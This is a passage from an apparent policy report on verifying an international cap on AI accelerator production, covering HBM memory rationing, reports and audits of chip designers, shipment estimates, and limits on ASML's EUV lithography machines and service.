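| Amazon Trainium3 | 4 | 144 | 20,200 | 250,000 | 320,000 |

An inspector who knew only that a million stacks had left the factories could misjudge the number of accelerators by a factor of two and their computing power by a factor of almost four. Counting gigabytes instead of stacks barely helps, because the 36 million gigabytes in a million Rubin stacks would be enough for 125,000 Rubins, 187,500 TPUs or 250,000 Trainium3s.

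Sales records would remove much of this error, because the memory maker's invoices identify the buyer. The type of memory also helps, since Rubin uses HBM4 and the other two use HBM3E. If Nvidia bought a million HBM4 stacks in late 2026, nearly all of them were probably for Rubin. Uncertainty would remain where a buyer uses the same memory in several products, or where an intermediary such as Broadcom buys for more than one designer.

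### Supply in late 2026

SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

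The companies don't publish a full list of the plants that handle HBM, but these are the main ones:

| Company | Main HBM sites | Sites planned or being added |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Yongin, South Korea; Indiana |
| Samsung | Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and Cheonan, South Korea | More lines at existing sites |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung, Taiwan | Singapore; Idaho |

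Inspectors would therefore start with about seven sites, fewer than for leading-edge foundries or advanced packaging. South Korea has legal authority over five of them and roughly four-fifths of the supply, so rationing would need its agreement.

Demand far exceeds what these plants can make. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM output through 2029 was effectively sold out (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expects the wider memory shortage to last through 2030. Micron has contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*) and expects memory to become even scarcer in 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, 2026, *Memory boom*).

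New plants will take time to add supply. SK hynix's newest Cheongju plant, M15X, was due to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The research firm Counterpoint doesn't expect the industry's main new plants to start production until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

Memory has also become the largest part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on components by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the increase is clear. If every component's cost is off by as much as possible, in whichever direction shifts memory's share the most, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap slightly. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of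 the increase.

This gives designers a strong reason to use less HBM even without a ration. It also means they keep careful records of their HBM, which inspectors could use.

### How a ration would work

An inspectorate could give each designer an annual allowance of stacks, and the three memory makers would ship only up to that amount. A designer that needs eight stacks per accelerator can build at most one accelerator for every eight stacks it receives, regardless of the processor's design. Inspectors would need the published specifications of finished accelerators to convert a limit on computing power into stacks, but they wouldn't need to open layout files or predict how fast an unfinished chip will run.

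Suppose governments wanted to limit annual production to 5 million H100-equivalents. Rubin provides about 1.1 H100-equivalents per stack, the most of the three products in the table, so a safe ration would be about 4.5 million stacks. If Google and Amazon received some of these stacks, total computing power would fall well below the limit, because their accelerators provide fewer H100-equivalents per stack. Google and Amazon would probably object to a uniform ration for the same reason.

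Memory makers already allocate supply in a similar way. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, which cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers pay deposits to show that they will buy the memory. An inspectorate could use these contracts to see planned deliveries years ahead, but governments would have to override some of them.

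Rationing HBM would cost the memory makers less in 2026 than a year earlier, because the ordinary DRAM they could make instead now sells for much more. 凤凰网 reports that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost five times as much as a year before, although the industry shipped only about 4% more memory. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the same period. Given Epoch AI's estimate that HBM revenue was $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, these figures imply that HBM fell from about 22% of DRAM revenue to about 10%.

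Rationing HBM would also help phone and PC makers. The memory shortage has squeezed their margins and made price rises hard to avoid (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, so each gigabyte of HBM not made because of rationing could free enough capacity for about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

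The same flexibility makes a ration easier to reverse. If a government left the agreement, its memory makers could switch DRAM lines back to HBM. The main limit would be their equipment for making vias and stacking dies. SK hynix is also building new plant shells early and plans to install equipment as demand requires. Inspectors would have to track orders for bonding machines as well as count stacks.

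### How designers could stretch a ration

Designers already get more computing power from each stack with every generation. The H100, from 2022, has five working stacks and a TPP of about 15,800, or 3,160 per stack. Rubin, four years later, has 17,500 per stack, 5.5 times as much. A fixed ration of stacks would therefore have allowed about 50% more computing power each year over that period.

Designers could adapt even faster, as Nvidia's response to the current shortage shows. Nvidia originally announced a version of its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, with 1 terabyte of HBM4E in 16 stacks. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Nvidia has tested versions with only 192 or 256 gigabytes, some with fewer stacks. The memory planned for one original Rubin Ultra would be enough for about five of the smallest version. Nvidia had not settled the final specification as of August, according to *HBM 부족에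 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026).

SK hynix described the move to shorter stacks as a way for customers to build more accelerators from limited supply. A customer that switches from 12 layers to 8 gets 50% more stacks from the same number of memory dies. Each stack may also hold almost as much if the customer moves from HBM4 to HBM4E. If an HBM4E die holds 4 gigabytes and an HBM4 die holds 3, an 8-layer HBM4E stack holds 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

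Rationing stacks encourages designers to order taller stacks, while rationing gigabytes encourages them to put less memory in each accelerator. An agreement could limit both, but it would still have to lower the limits regularly as processors improved or include each product's total processing performance (TPP) in the calculation.

Designers can shrink an accelerator's memory only so far before they waste some of its processors' speed. An accelerator needs memory for the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and for its working data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the parameters alone. That would fit in four Rubin GPUs but would take six accelerators with 192 gigabytes each. Using more accelerators also means sending more data between them, which can leave some of the processors' speed unused.

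### Accelerators without HBM

Some accelerators keep data on the processor die, in memory called SRAM. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per gigabyte. The original chip from the American company Groq has 230 megabytes of SRAM on a die of about 725 square millimetres. Holding a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than 300 of these chips, while one Nvidia B300 could hold four copies of the model.

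Such chips run a trained model quickly for each user. Training on them is much harder because it also requires storing intermediate results and adjustments. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model. Storing that much would take four B300s or nearly 4,900 of Groq's original chips, not counting other working data.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and announced a rack of 256 newer Groq-based chips in March 2026. The whole rack has about 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the HBM in one Rubin GPU. Nvidia designed it to work alongside Vera Rubin racks, which handle the work that needs more memory. An HBM count would include only the Rubin GPUs in such a system.

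Cerebras, another American company, makes a processor from an entire wafer. The current version has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. It can train large models by storing the parameters in separate cabinets of ordinary memory and sending them to the wafer layer by layer. Cerebras advertises a speed equivalent to more than 120 H100s, but this probably assumes that the processor skips many calculations involving zeros. Without skipping them, its speed is probably closer to that of 16 H100s.

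Neither Nvidia nor Cerebras publishes unit sales for these products, but one large order indicates their scale. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028. At about 23 kilowatts per system, that is at most 33,000 wafers. If each wafer equals 16 H100s, the order comes to about 520,000 H100-equivalents. By late 2026 Nvidia was shipping about 640,000 H100-equivalents of Rubin GPUs every month. SRAM accelerators were therefore still a small gap in a count based on HBM, though a strict HBM ration would encourage designers to make many more of them.

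Accelerators with ordinary memory are a bigger problem, because a count of HBM misses them. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, more than three times that of the H20, which uses HBM. Nvidia sells a server version and doesn't report how many it ships. Its gaming cards also use GDDR7, and the industry sells tens of millions of graphics cards a year, although most are far less powerful.

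Slower memory restricts what these products can do. A processor has to read most of a typical model's parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user. The RTX PRO 6000 reads about 1.6 terabytes per second, so it could produce at most 23 tokens per second with a 70-gigabyte model, compared with at most 114 for the B300, which reads 8 terabytes per second. The gap narrows when a processor handles many requests together, because it can reuse each parameter after reading it. Training also reuses parameters heavily, but the RTX PRO 6000 lacks the B300's fast links to other processors, so large training runs on it are inefficient.

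Export controls have already pushed Nvidia away from HBM. After the US government restricted the H20, Nvidia said it would develop a chip for China, the B30, with GDDR7 memory instead and the ability to link several GPUs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Intel and Qualcomm have announced accelerators that run models using low-power memory similar to that in phones. Governments couldn't ration GDDR7 or phone memory without also restricting consumer electronics.

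A foundry count would catch most accelerators without HBM, because they need large processor dies, but it would have to cover processes older than the current leading edge. GlobalFoundries made Groq's original chip on a 14-nanometre process, and the chip's TPP is about 6,000, above the main US threshold of 4,800. An HBM ration could limit the accelerators best suited to large-scale training, but capping the total number of accelerators would also require a separate limit on processor dies.

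### Stockpiles and the 2024 export control

HBM keeps for years in suitable storage, so buyers can stockpile it before rationing begins. Even normal stocks can be large. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, the $3.8 billion of raw materials that Nvidia held in January 2026 included about $1.4 billion of HBM, enough for roughly 330,000 B300s at $15 per gigabyte. A designer that expected rationing would try to buy much more.

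Chinese companies did this before the American restrictions of December 2024. BIS published the rule on 2 December but gave companies until the end of the month to comply with the HBM controls. The rule applied to sales to China from any country if the memory depended on American technology, so it covered the South Korean suppliers as well as Micron. Samsung sent an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. Epoch AI calculates that they were worth $1.3–1.7 billion if they were mostly older 16-gigabyte stacks.

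Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four such stacks per processor die, so 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million dies. One month of purchases could therefore have supplied memory for more than half of the dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. That is more than a year's production at the rate SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025.

The rule also left a way to keep importing HBM. It didn't apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, because separate rules covered the processor. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that HBM was reaching China in packages with cheap, weak processors, joined by solder that made the stacks easy to remove. A count that traced each stack's serial number to a registered accelerator would have shown that these packages made no sense as products.

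The restrictions still seem to have hurt China. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that China was pressing the United States to relax them, and that some experts considered HBM a key obstacle to producing Huawei's accelerators. How long the restrictions remain effective depends largely on how soon the Chinese memory maker CXMT can produce HBM in volume.

An agreement to ration HBM would need to avoid a similar rush to stockpile. Governments could limit deliveries from the day they announced the ration and require designers, memory makers and packaging plants to declare their stocks. Inspectors could check these declarations by reading the serial numbers of a sample and comparing the declared totals with the memory makers' past sales. Governments could then subtract the declared stocks from future allowances, so that designers would gain nothing by buying early.

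## Reports from accelerator designers and cloud companies' chip programs

A designer sets each product's clock speed and decides which blocks to switch off, so it knows the TPP that a foundry can only estimate from the layout.

The designer also knows its total orders, while each foundry or packaging company knows only the orders it receives. Those orders reveal less about the total as designers add suppliers. MediaTek is Google's second TPU partner, alongside Broadcom, according to 龙, in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星*. An analyst's forecast for 2028 suggests that Google may also need Intel's foundry (Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*). Finally, the designer knows its first buyer, while a packaging plant often ships to a contract manufacturer and may not know who paid for the accelerators.

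### What to put in the report

An agreement could require each designer to file a report with these items:

| Item | What the designer would enter | Use to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Model and TPP | Every version of a product, with its highest TPP | Converts a number of units into computing power |
| Units ordered | Orders with all suppliers, by expected delivery month | Gives warning of future output |
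| Units received | Packages that passed final test | Opens the designer's account |
| Units sold or kept for own use | Deliveries to customers and to the designer's own data centres | Shows how many left the stock |
| Units held | Stock at each warehouse | Allows a physical check |
| Serial ranges | First and last serial number in each batch | Lets inspectors ask for particular accelerators |
| Consignee | Company and address receiving each batch | Gives inspectors a place to look |

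As at the foundry, the numbers have to balance, so sales, own use and scrap must account for every unit that has left the stock. The Chinese designer Cambricon already publishes some of these numbers. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold, so its stock should have grown by about 10,200. The growth rates in the same report imply that it made about 25,000 chips in 2024 but sold about 38,900. Epoch AI attributes the difference to cheap chips for small devices. Cambricon could also have sold older accelerators from stock, but the published totals combine all its products, so they can't show which explanation is right. A report that broke the totals down by model and included opening stocks could.

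The agreement would also have to define the unit being counted. In late 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang reported 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped. He counted the two processor dies in each package separately, so the usual count, by package, would be 3 million.

Designers should probably report monthly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If designers filed quarterly reports 30 days after the quarter ended, as foundries do under the US rules, the oldest sales in them would be four months old. At that growth rate, the computing power being sold would have risen by more than a third by then.

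Inspectors would have to keep order data secret. In November 2026, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut about 1 million units from its 2027 orders of the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i, mainly the more expensive version (Sina, *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台*, 2026). The cut was about a fifth of the order, and Broadcom's shares fell 11%, according to *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (Seyfferth, 2026). An inspectorate would hold figures like these for every designer, and anyone who leaked them could help investors profit.

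### Who would report in late 2026

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026). Nvidia and AMD both design accelerators for sale. Many of Nvidia's accelerators go to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers, so Nvidia would often report a server maker as the consignee.

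Google designs the overall architecture of most TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Both companies would need to report, because Broadcom has the purchase orders but doesn't know how many TPUs Google gets through MediaTek. Serial numbers would keep inspectors from counting a TPU twice if both companies reported it. Amazon and its design partners, Marvell and Alchip, would all have to report for the same reason.

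Microsoft has deployed its Maia accelerator but has published little about volumes. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most were early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

Broadcom is helping more companies enter the field. In 2024, its main customers for custom accelerators were Google and Meta. By June 2026, it also had Anthropic, OpenAI and two unnamed customers that had placed orders worth $6 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Anthropic buys Google's TPUs, but OpenAI has its own design, which Broadcom has begun shipping, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

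These companies tend to announce orders by electrical power. OpenAI has committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts of its Broadcom chips in 2027, and Meta's first order under a new agreement is for 1 gigawatt. If each chip and its share of the data centre used 1 to 2 kilowatts, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts could mean 650,000 to 1.3 million chips. Reporting the number of chips would remove this ambiguity.

In China, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon together shipped roughly another 390,000.

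More than a dozen designers would have to report, including Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova. The American list of approved designers would be a useful starting point for a register, though it also includes companies that make no accelerators. Some large cloud companies would report only as consignees. Oracle, for instance, uses Nvidia and AMD accelerators in its data centres instead of designing its own, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

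### Estimating chips that companies sell

Without such reports, outsiders have to estimate shipments. Epoch AI does this for companies that sell their accelerators by dividing the revenue from each chip model by its average price.

Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of data-centre computing revenue for the year to January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 brought in about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion. At an average price of about $12,200, that is 1.1 million H20s, though Epoch AI's 2024 price range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives anything from 890,000 to 1.3 million. Reuters reported that other analysts estimated about 1 million.

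Huang's disclosures provide a better test of Epoch AI's model. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the H100 and H200 and 15% too low for Blackwell. Epoch AI may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set its Blackwell prices too high.

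AMD's accelerator sales are harder to estimate because the company reports accelerators and ordinary server processors together. It disclosed that accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's main model sells for $10,000 to $15,000, which would mean roughly 330,000 to 500,000 units.

### Estimating chips that companies keep

A cloud company that designs accelerators for its own data centres earns no revenue from selling them. It rents out computing time or uses the chips for its own products, and neither activity has a fixed relation to the number of chips.

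For Google, Epoch AI gets around this by using what Google pays Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, of which about 65%, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Google probably accounted for about 90% of that, or $12 billion. To find the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the estimated cost of its dies, memory, packaging and other parts and then adds Broadcom's profit:

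price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. Broadcom's price would be $10,000 at a 50% gross margin and $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000, compared with $4,100 for the smaller v6e. At those prices, Google's $12 billion could have bought 1 million v7s or 2.9 million v6es, so the estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed mix. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%.

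Epoch AI's Josh You most recently found that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second (*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Google moved to more powerful chips. Broadcom's revenue allows a rough check. The company earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third financial quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Using the 2025 shares and a price of $12,000 per TPU, that implies about 810,000 TPUs. The close match is partly luck, because prices and customers have changed. If Google's share had fallen to 78%, as HSBC forecast for 2026, the estimate would be about 700,000.

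Estimating the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue is becoming less reliable. Anthropic has switched its order from complete systems to chips, according to TMTPost's *博通 AVGO*, so Broadcom will earn less revenue for the same number of TPUs. TPUs that Google gets through MediaTek won't appear in Broadcom's accounts.

Google no longer keeps all its TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025 that Anthropic would get up to 1 million TPUs, a deal SemiAnalysis had reported earlier. A year later, OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and Oracle planned to rent them out, according to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026). These sales will give inspectors invoices and consignees to check, but they will also spread TPUs among more owners.

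Amazon's chip program leaves less financial evidence than Google's because Amazon does more of the design work itself. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips, starting with two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that these held about 1 million. Epoch AI then added the chips it thought Anthropic used at other sites and those used by Amazon and its other customers, for a total of 2.5 million. The next month, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, which showed that the estimate was about 80% too high even though Epoch AI's figure for the largest sites was fairly good.

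### The latest estimates and their error ranges

These estimates cover different periods, so the numbers of units are not directly comparable:

| Designer | Estimated accelerators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Roughly 6 million in 2026 | Revenue and prices |
| Google, through Broadcom | About 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 | Broadcom's revenue and production costs |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025 | Amazon's announcement |
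| AMD | 330,000–500,000 in 2024 | Revenue and prices |
| Huawei | 1.5 million in 2026 | Analysts' estimates |
| Cambricon | About 110,000 in 2025 | Annual report |

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) is the source of the 2026 figures for Nvidia and Huawei. Huawei will make a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, with about 1/25 of the total computing power, so a report needs to include TPP as well as units.

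Epoch AI estimated 800,000 Huawei accelerators for 2025 after comparing several analysts' figures, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only accelerators made entirely in China, without TSMC's dies or imported memory.

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the highest value is about twice the lowest. Its estimate for Nvidia's A100 in the third quarter of 2022, for example, is 215,200, with a range of 165,500 to 279,500. The range for Google's TPU v4i chip in the next quarter is proportionally wider, from 12,600 to 31,200. The intervals can also fail to account for errors in the model itself, as the Trainium2 estimate showed.

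Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many accelerators come from Microsoft, Meta, Intel or the start-ups. It thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. But the designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the others could have added as many as 2 million, which is too many to leave uncounted when enforcing a cap.

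### Designers on the five tests

Designer reports can cover a company's AI accelerators and leave out its other products. If the reports are honest, they also give inspectors far better data than outside estimates.

Designers do badly on the other tests. They don't need a factory, so inspectors can't watch a production line or measure its capacity. A new designer needs engineers, software and a foundry willing to take its order, and companies such as Broadcom will do much of the work. If an agreement covered only a fixed list of designers, customers could buy from a new one. Foundries could prevent this by refusing to make an accelerator until its designer had joined the register. Inspectors would then learn of a new designer when it placed its first order.

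A cap would also give designers a reason to under-report, because each accelerator they left out would be one more they could sell or use. With no cap in place, Nvidia and Amazon have both volunteered large totals, probably because high sales impress investors. The accuracy of those disclosures is therefore weak evidence that designers would report honestly under a cap.

Designers can reduce output by cancelling orders, as Google reportedly did with the TPU 8i. This is often the cheapest way to comply with a cap, because the designer can choose which products to cut and can act before the foundry starts processing the wafers. But the foundry still controls the machines, so it can sell cancelled capacity to another designer. A designer that ignores its quota can also keep ordering until a factory refuses. A cap on designers therefore needs a matching limit at a factory.

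Designers could also deny access by refusing a buyer, though the buyer may get its accelerators through a reseller or turn to another designer.

### Audits and penalties

Governments could audit designers to detect under-reporting. A designer has to pay for every wafer, memory stack and package, so auditors could compare its reports with its payments. They could also count the stock in its warehouses. The inspectorate should choose and pay the auditors, since a designer could pressure a firm that depended on it for fees.

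For a cloud company that keeps its chips, auditors could check its reports against the asset records it uses to calculate depreciation, then visit its data centres and read serial numbers. If 1% of the accelerators there were missing from the reports, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This works only at sites that auditors know about, and a company hiding accelerators would presumably put them elsewhere.

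Penalties for underreporting would have to be large. If Nvidia left 1% of its 6 million accelerators out of its report for 2026, those 60,000 accelerators would bring in $1.8 billion of profit, at a price of $40,000 each and a gross margin of 75%. If auditors had a one-in-four chance of discovering the omission, the fine would have to exceed $7.2 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. For comparison, TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more over the dies that reached Huawei.

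Fines work less well against a cloud company, because extra computing power might be worth more to it than any sum a regulator could realistically charge. The inspectorate could instead subtract several accelerators from the company's future allowance for each one it hid. Governments could also make executives personally liable for false reports. American law already does this for company accounts, and executives who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison.

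None of this would deter a company whose government wanted it to cheat. Audits would also have done little about Sophgo, which would presumably have named a false recipient for the TSMC dies that went to Huawei. Inspectors should therefore rely on the factories for the number of accelerators made and treat the designer's figure as a claim to check.

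## Limiting EUV lithography machines

Every leading-edge foundry that makes accelerator dies depends on EUV lithography machines from one company, ASML. Instead of regulating the foundries, governments could limit how many machines ASML sells, restrict who may buy them, or stop ASML from servicing them. The machines are easy to count, but they print almost every kind of advanced chip, so counting them provides little information about how many accelerators exist. A limit on sales would take more than a year to restrain accelerator production and would probably affect other industries first.

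### Why the machines are easy to control

McGuire (2025) told a congressional committee in *Protecting the Foundation* that an EUV machine is the size of a bus, contains over 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship. Inside, a laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light. Extremely smooth mirrors direct the light onto the wafer. IAPS estimates that ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to commercialise the technology, so a country that can't buy a machine can't quickly build its own.

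An EUV machine would also be hard to hide. ASML's engineers install it at the customer's factory, and it is useless without a cleanroom full of other equipment. ASML then supplies parts, software and maintenance, so its service records show where each machine is. An inspectorate could use ASML's sales list to visit every machine and check its serial number.

### How many machines exist and who owns them

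ASML's annual results list 44 EUV machines sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The 2025 machines brought in €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each. Prices range from $150 million to $400 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). ASML's yearly sales add up to roughly 310 machines by the end of 2025, most of which are presumably still in use.

ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), about 36% more than in 2025. If EUV sales grew almost as fast, ASML would sell about 60 EUV machines in 2026, bringing the total to around 370.

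ASML said in October 2026 that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If both increases applied to EUV, ASML could build about 78 new machines in 2027 and 101 in 2028.

Six companies own nearly all the machines in commercial use, and TSMC has the most:

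| Company | What it prints with EUV |
|---|---|
| TSMC | Accelerators and processors for phones, PCs and servers |
| Samsung | Phone processors, other logic chips and memory |
| Intel | Mainly its own PC and server processors |
| SK hynix | Memory, including dies for HBM |
| Micron | Its newest types of memory |
| Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry | Trial production of 2-nanometre logic chips |

Inspectors would find EUV machines at fewer than 20 production sites: the 11 with advanced logic lines, several memory plants, and Rapidus's factory in northern Japan.

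### Why counting machines doesn't count accelerators

An EUV machine works the same way whatever chip it is printing. To switch from phone processors to accelerators, the operator loads different masks and settings. Inspectors can identify accelerators from the machine's logs only by reading them alongside the foundry's register of designs.

The number of machines is also a poor guide to the number of accelerators, because making accelerators takes so little machine time. ASML rates its standard model at 220 wafers an hour, or 1.9 million exposures in a year of non-stop operation. Real output is lower because machines stop for maintenance and many layers need a longer exposure. If a machine achieved a third to a half of its rating, and each 3-nanometre wafer needed 25 EUV exposures, one machine could handle about 26,000 to 38,000 wafers a year.

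At its late-2026 rate of 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, Nvidia would need about 39,000 wafers a year for the processor dies, assuming a 70% yield. Making those wafers would take the EUV time of only one or two machines out of some 370. Even if this estimate is several times too low, Nvidia could double its output of Rubin dies without any visible change in the number of machines.

### How far existing capacity could stretch

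Foundries could also make many more accelerators by giving them wafers that now go to other products. The maximum increase depends only on the share of wafers that accelerators already use:

maximum increase = 1 ÷ accelerators' share of wafers

Epoch AI estimates that accelerators from the four largest American designers used about 12% of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. Existing wafer capacity could therefore have supplied up to about eight times as many accelerators (1 ÷ 0.12).

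Packaging and memory would have run out much sooner. The same designers used about 87% of CoWoS packaging and 90% of HBM by value, so the formula gives maximum increases of only 15% and 11%. The industry would have had to build far more capacity for both before it could use all the wafers.

AI has less room to expand its share of chip production in 2026. If it takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, as Chiam and colleagues expected, it could grow to about 1.7 times that amount by taking the rest. Under their forecast of 86% for 2027, it could grow to less than 1.2 times that year's amount.

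Those shares cover more than accelerators and leave out the 5-nanometre family, where phones and PCs probably still use much of the capacity. If foundries made equal numbers of 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, and accelerators took 60% of the former but only 12% of the latter, the combined share would be 36%. Foundries could then make about 2.8 times as many accelerators on existing lines. This rough figure is probably closer to the truth for 2026 than 8 or 1.7.

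Reallocation wouldn't take long, because a designer with a finished product already has its masks. The foundry could start extra wafers as soon as another customer gave up capacity, and the first additional accelerators would arrive about half a year later if HBM and packaging were available.

### Slowing the growth of total capacity

Governments could give ASML an annual quota of new machines. If ASML stopped all deliveries at the end of 2026, the world would have about 370 EUV machines at the end of 2028, a third fewer than the roughly 550 expected under ASML's plans.

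A halt in deliveries of EUV machines would take time to affect the supply of accelerators. A newly delivered machine needs perhaps three to six months of installation and testing before it can print chips for sale, and its first wafers then take about half a year to become accelerators. Machines delivered in December 2026 would therefore still be adding to the supply in late 2027, so a halt after that delivery would make almost no difference until then.

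After the last EUV machines were delivered, chipmakers could keep shifting wafers from other products to accelerators. Suppose accelerators used 36% of wafers in mid-2026, and the last deliveries raised total capacity by 20%. If accelerators' wafer use doubled every year, they would take up all the capacity in spring 2028. If their use grew by 50% a year, they would do so in mid-2029. Accelerator production would then level off without falling, because the existing machines would keep working. Total computing power would continue to grow as designers got more out of each wafer.

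Upgrades to existing machines would further delay the limit's effect. ASML's previous standard model was rated at 160 wafers an hour, and many of those machines are still in use. Upgrading 100 of them to 190 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as about 14 new machines. A quota would therefore have to cover upgrades or limit total exposures per hour instead of the number of machines. Foundries can also redesign a process to use fewer EUV exposures per wafer, as TSMC did with its 3-nanometre process.

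A quota on EUV machines would still help prevent a later surge in production. If members of an agreement kept adding machines while a cap limited accelerator production, a government that left could use the spare capacity immediately. Without that capacity, it would have to order machines and wait more than a year for any benefit.

### Withdrawing parts and service

Stopping maintenance would affect the machines that customers already have. ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, up from €1.96 billion a year earlier (ASML, 2025). Both figures include its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but they show how much paid work customers need from ASML after a sale.

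No chipmaker is publicly known to have run EUV machines for long without ASML's help. The nearest evidence comes from DUV machines, which need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's service. EUV machines are more complicated, and tin from the droplets used to produce their light gradually dirties the mirror that collects it. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, and that ASML could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

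If ASML withdrew service, the customer's output would probably begin to fall within weeks or months, depending on how many spare parts it had and whether it could take more from idle machines. Accelerator deliveries would fall later, because many wafers would already be past the EUV steps, which print the transistors and the finest wiring and are among the earlier layers. Those wafers would still need a couple of months of processing and then packaging. The fall in deliveries might therefore come six months to a year after service ended, or later if the designer had a large stock of unpackaged dies.

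Withdrawing service for EUV machines takes effect much faster than halting sales but is just as indiscriminate. ASML could withdraw service from one company or plant, but not from accelerator production alone, because accelerators are made on the same lines as phone and PC chips. A foundry could also reserve its last working machines for accelerators.

### The cost to other industries

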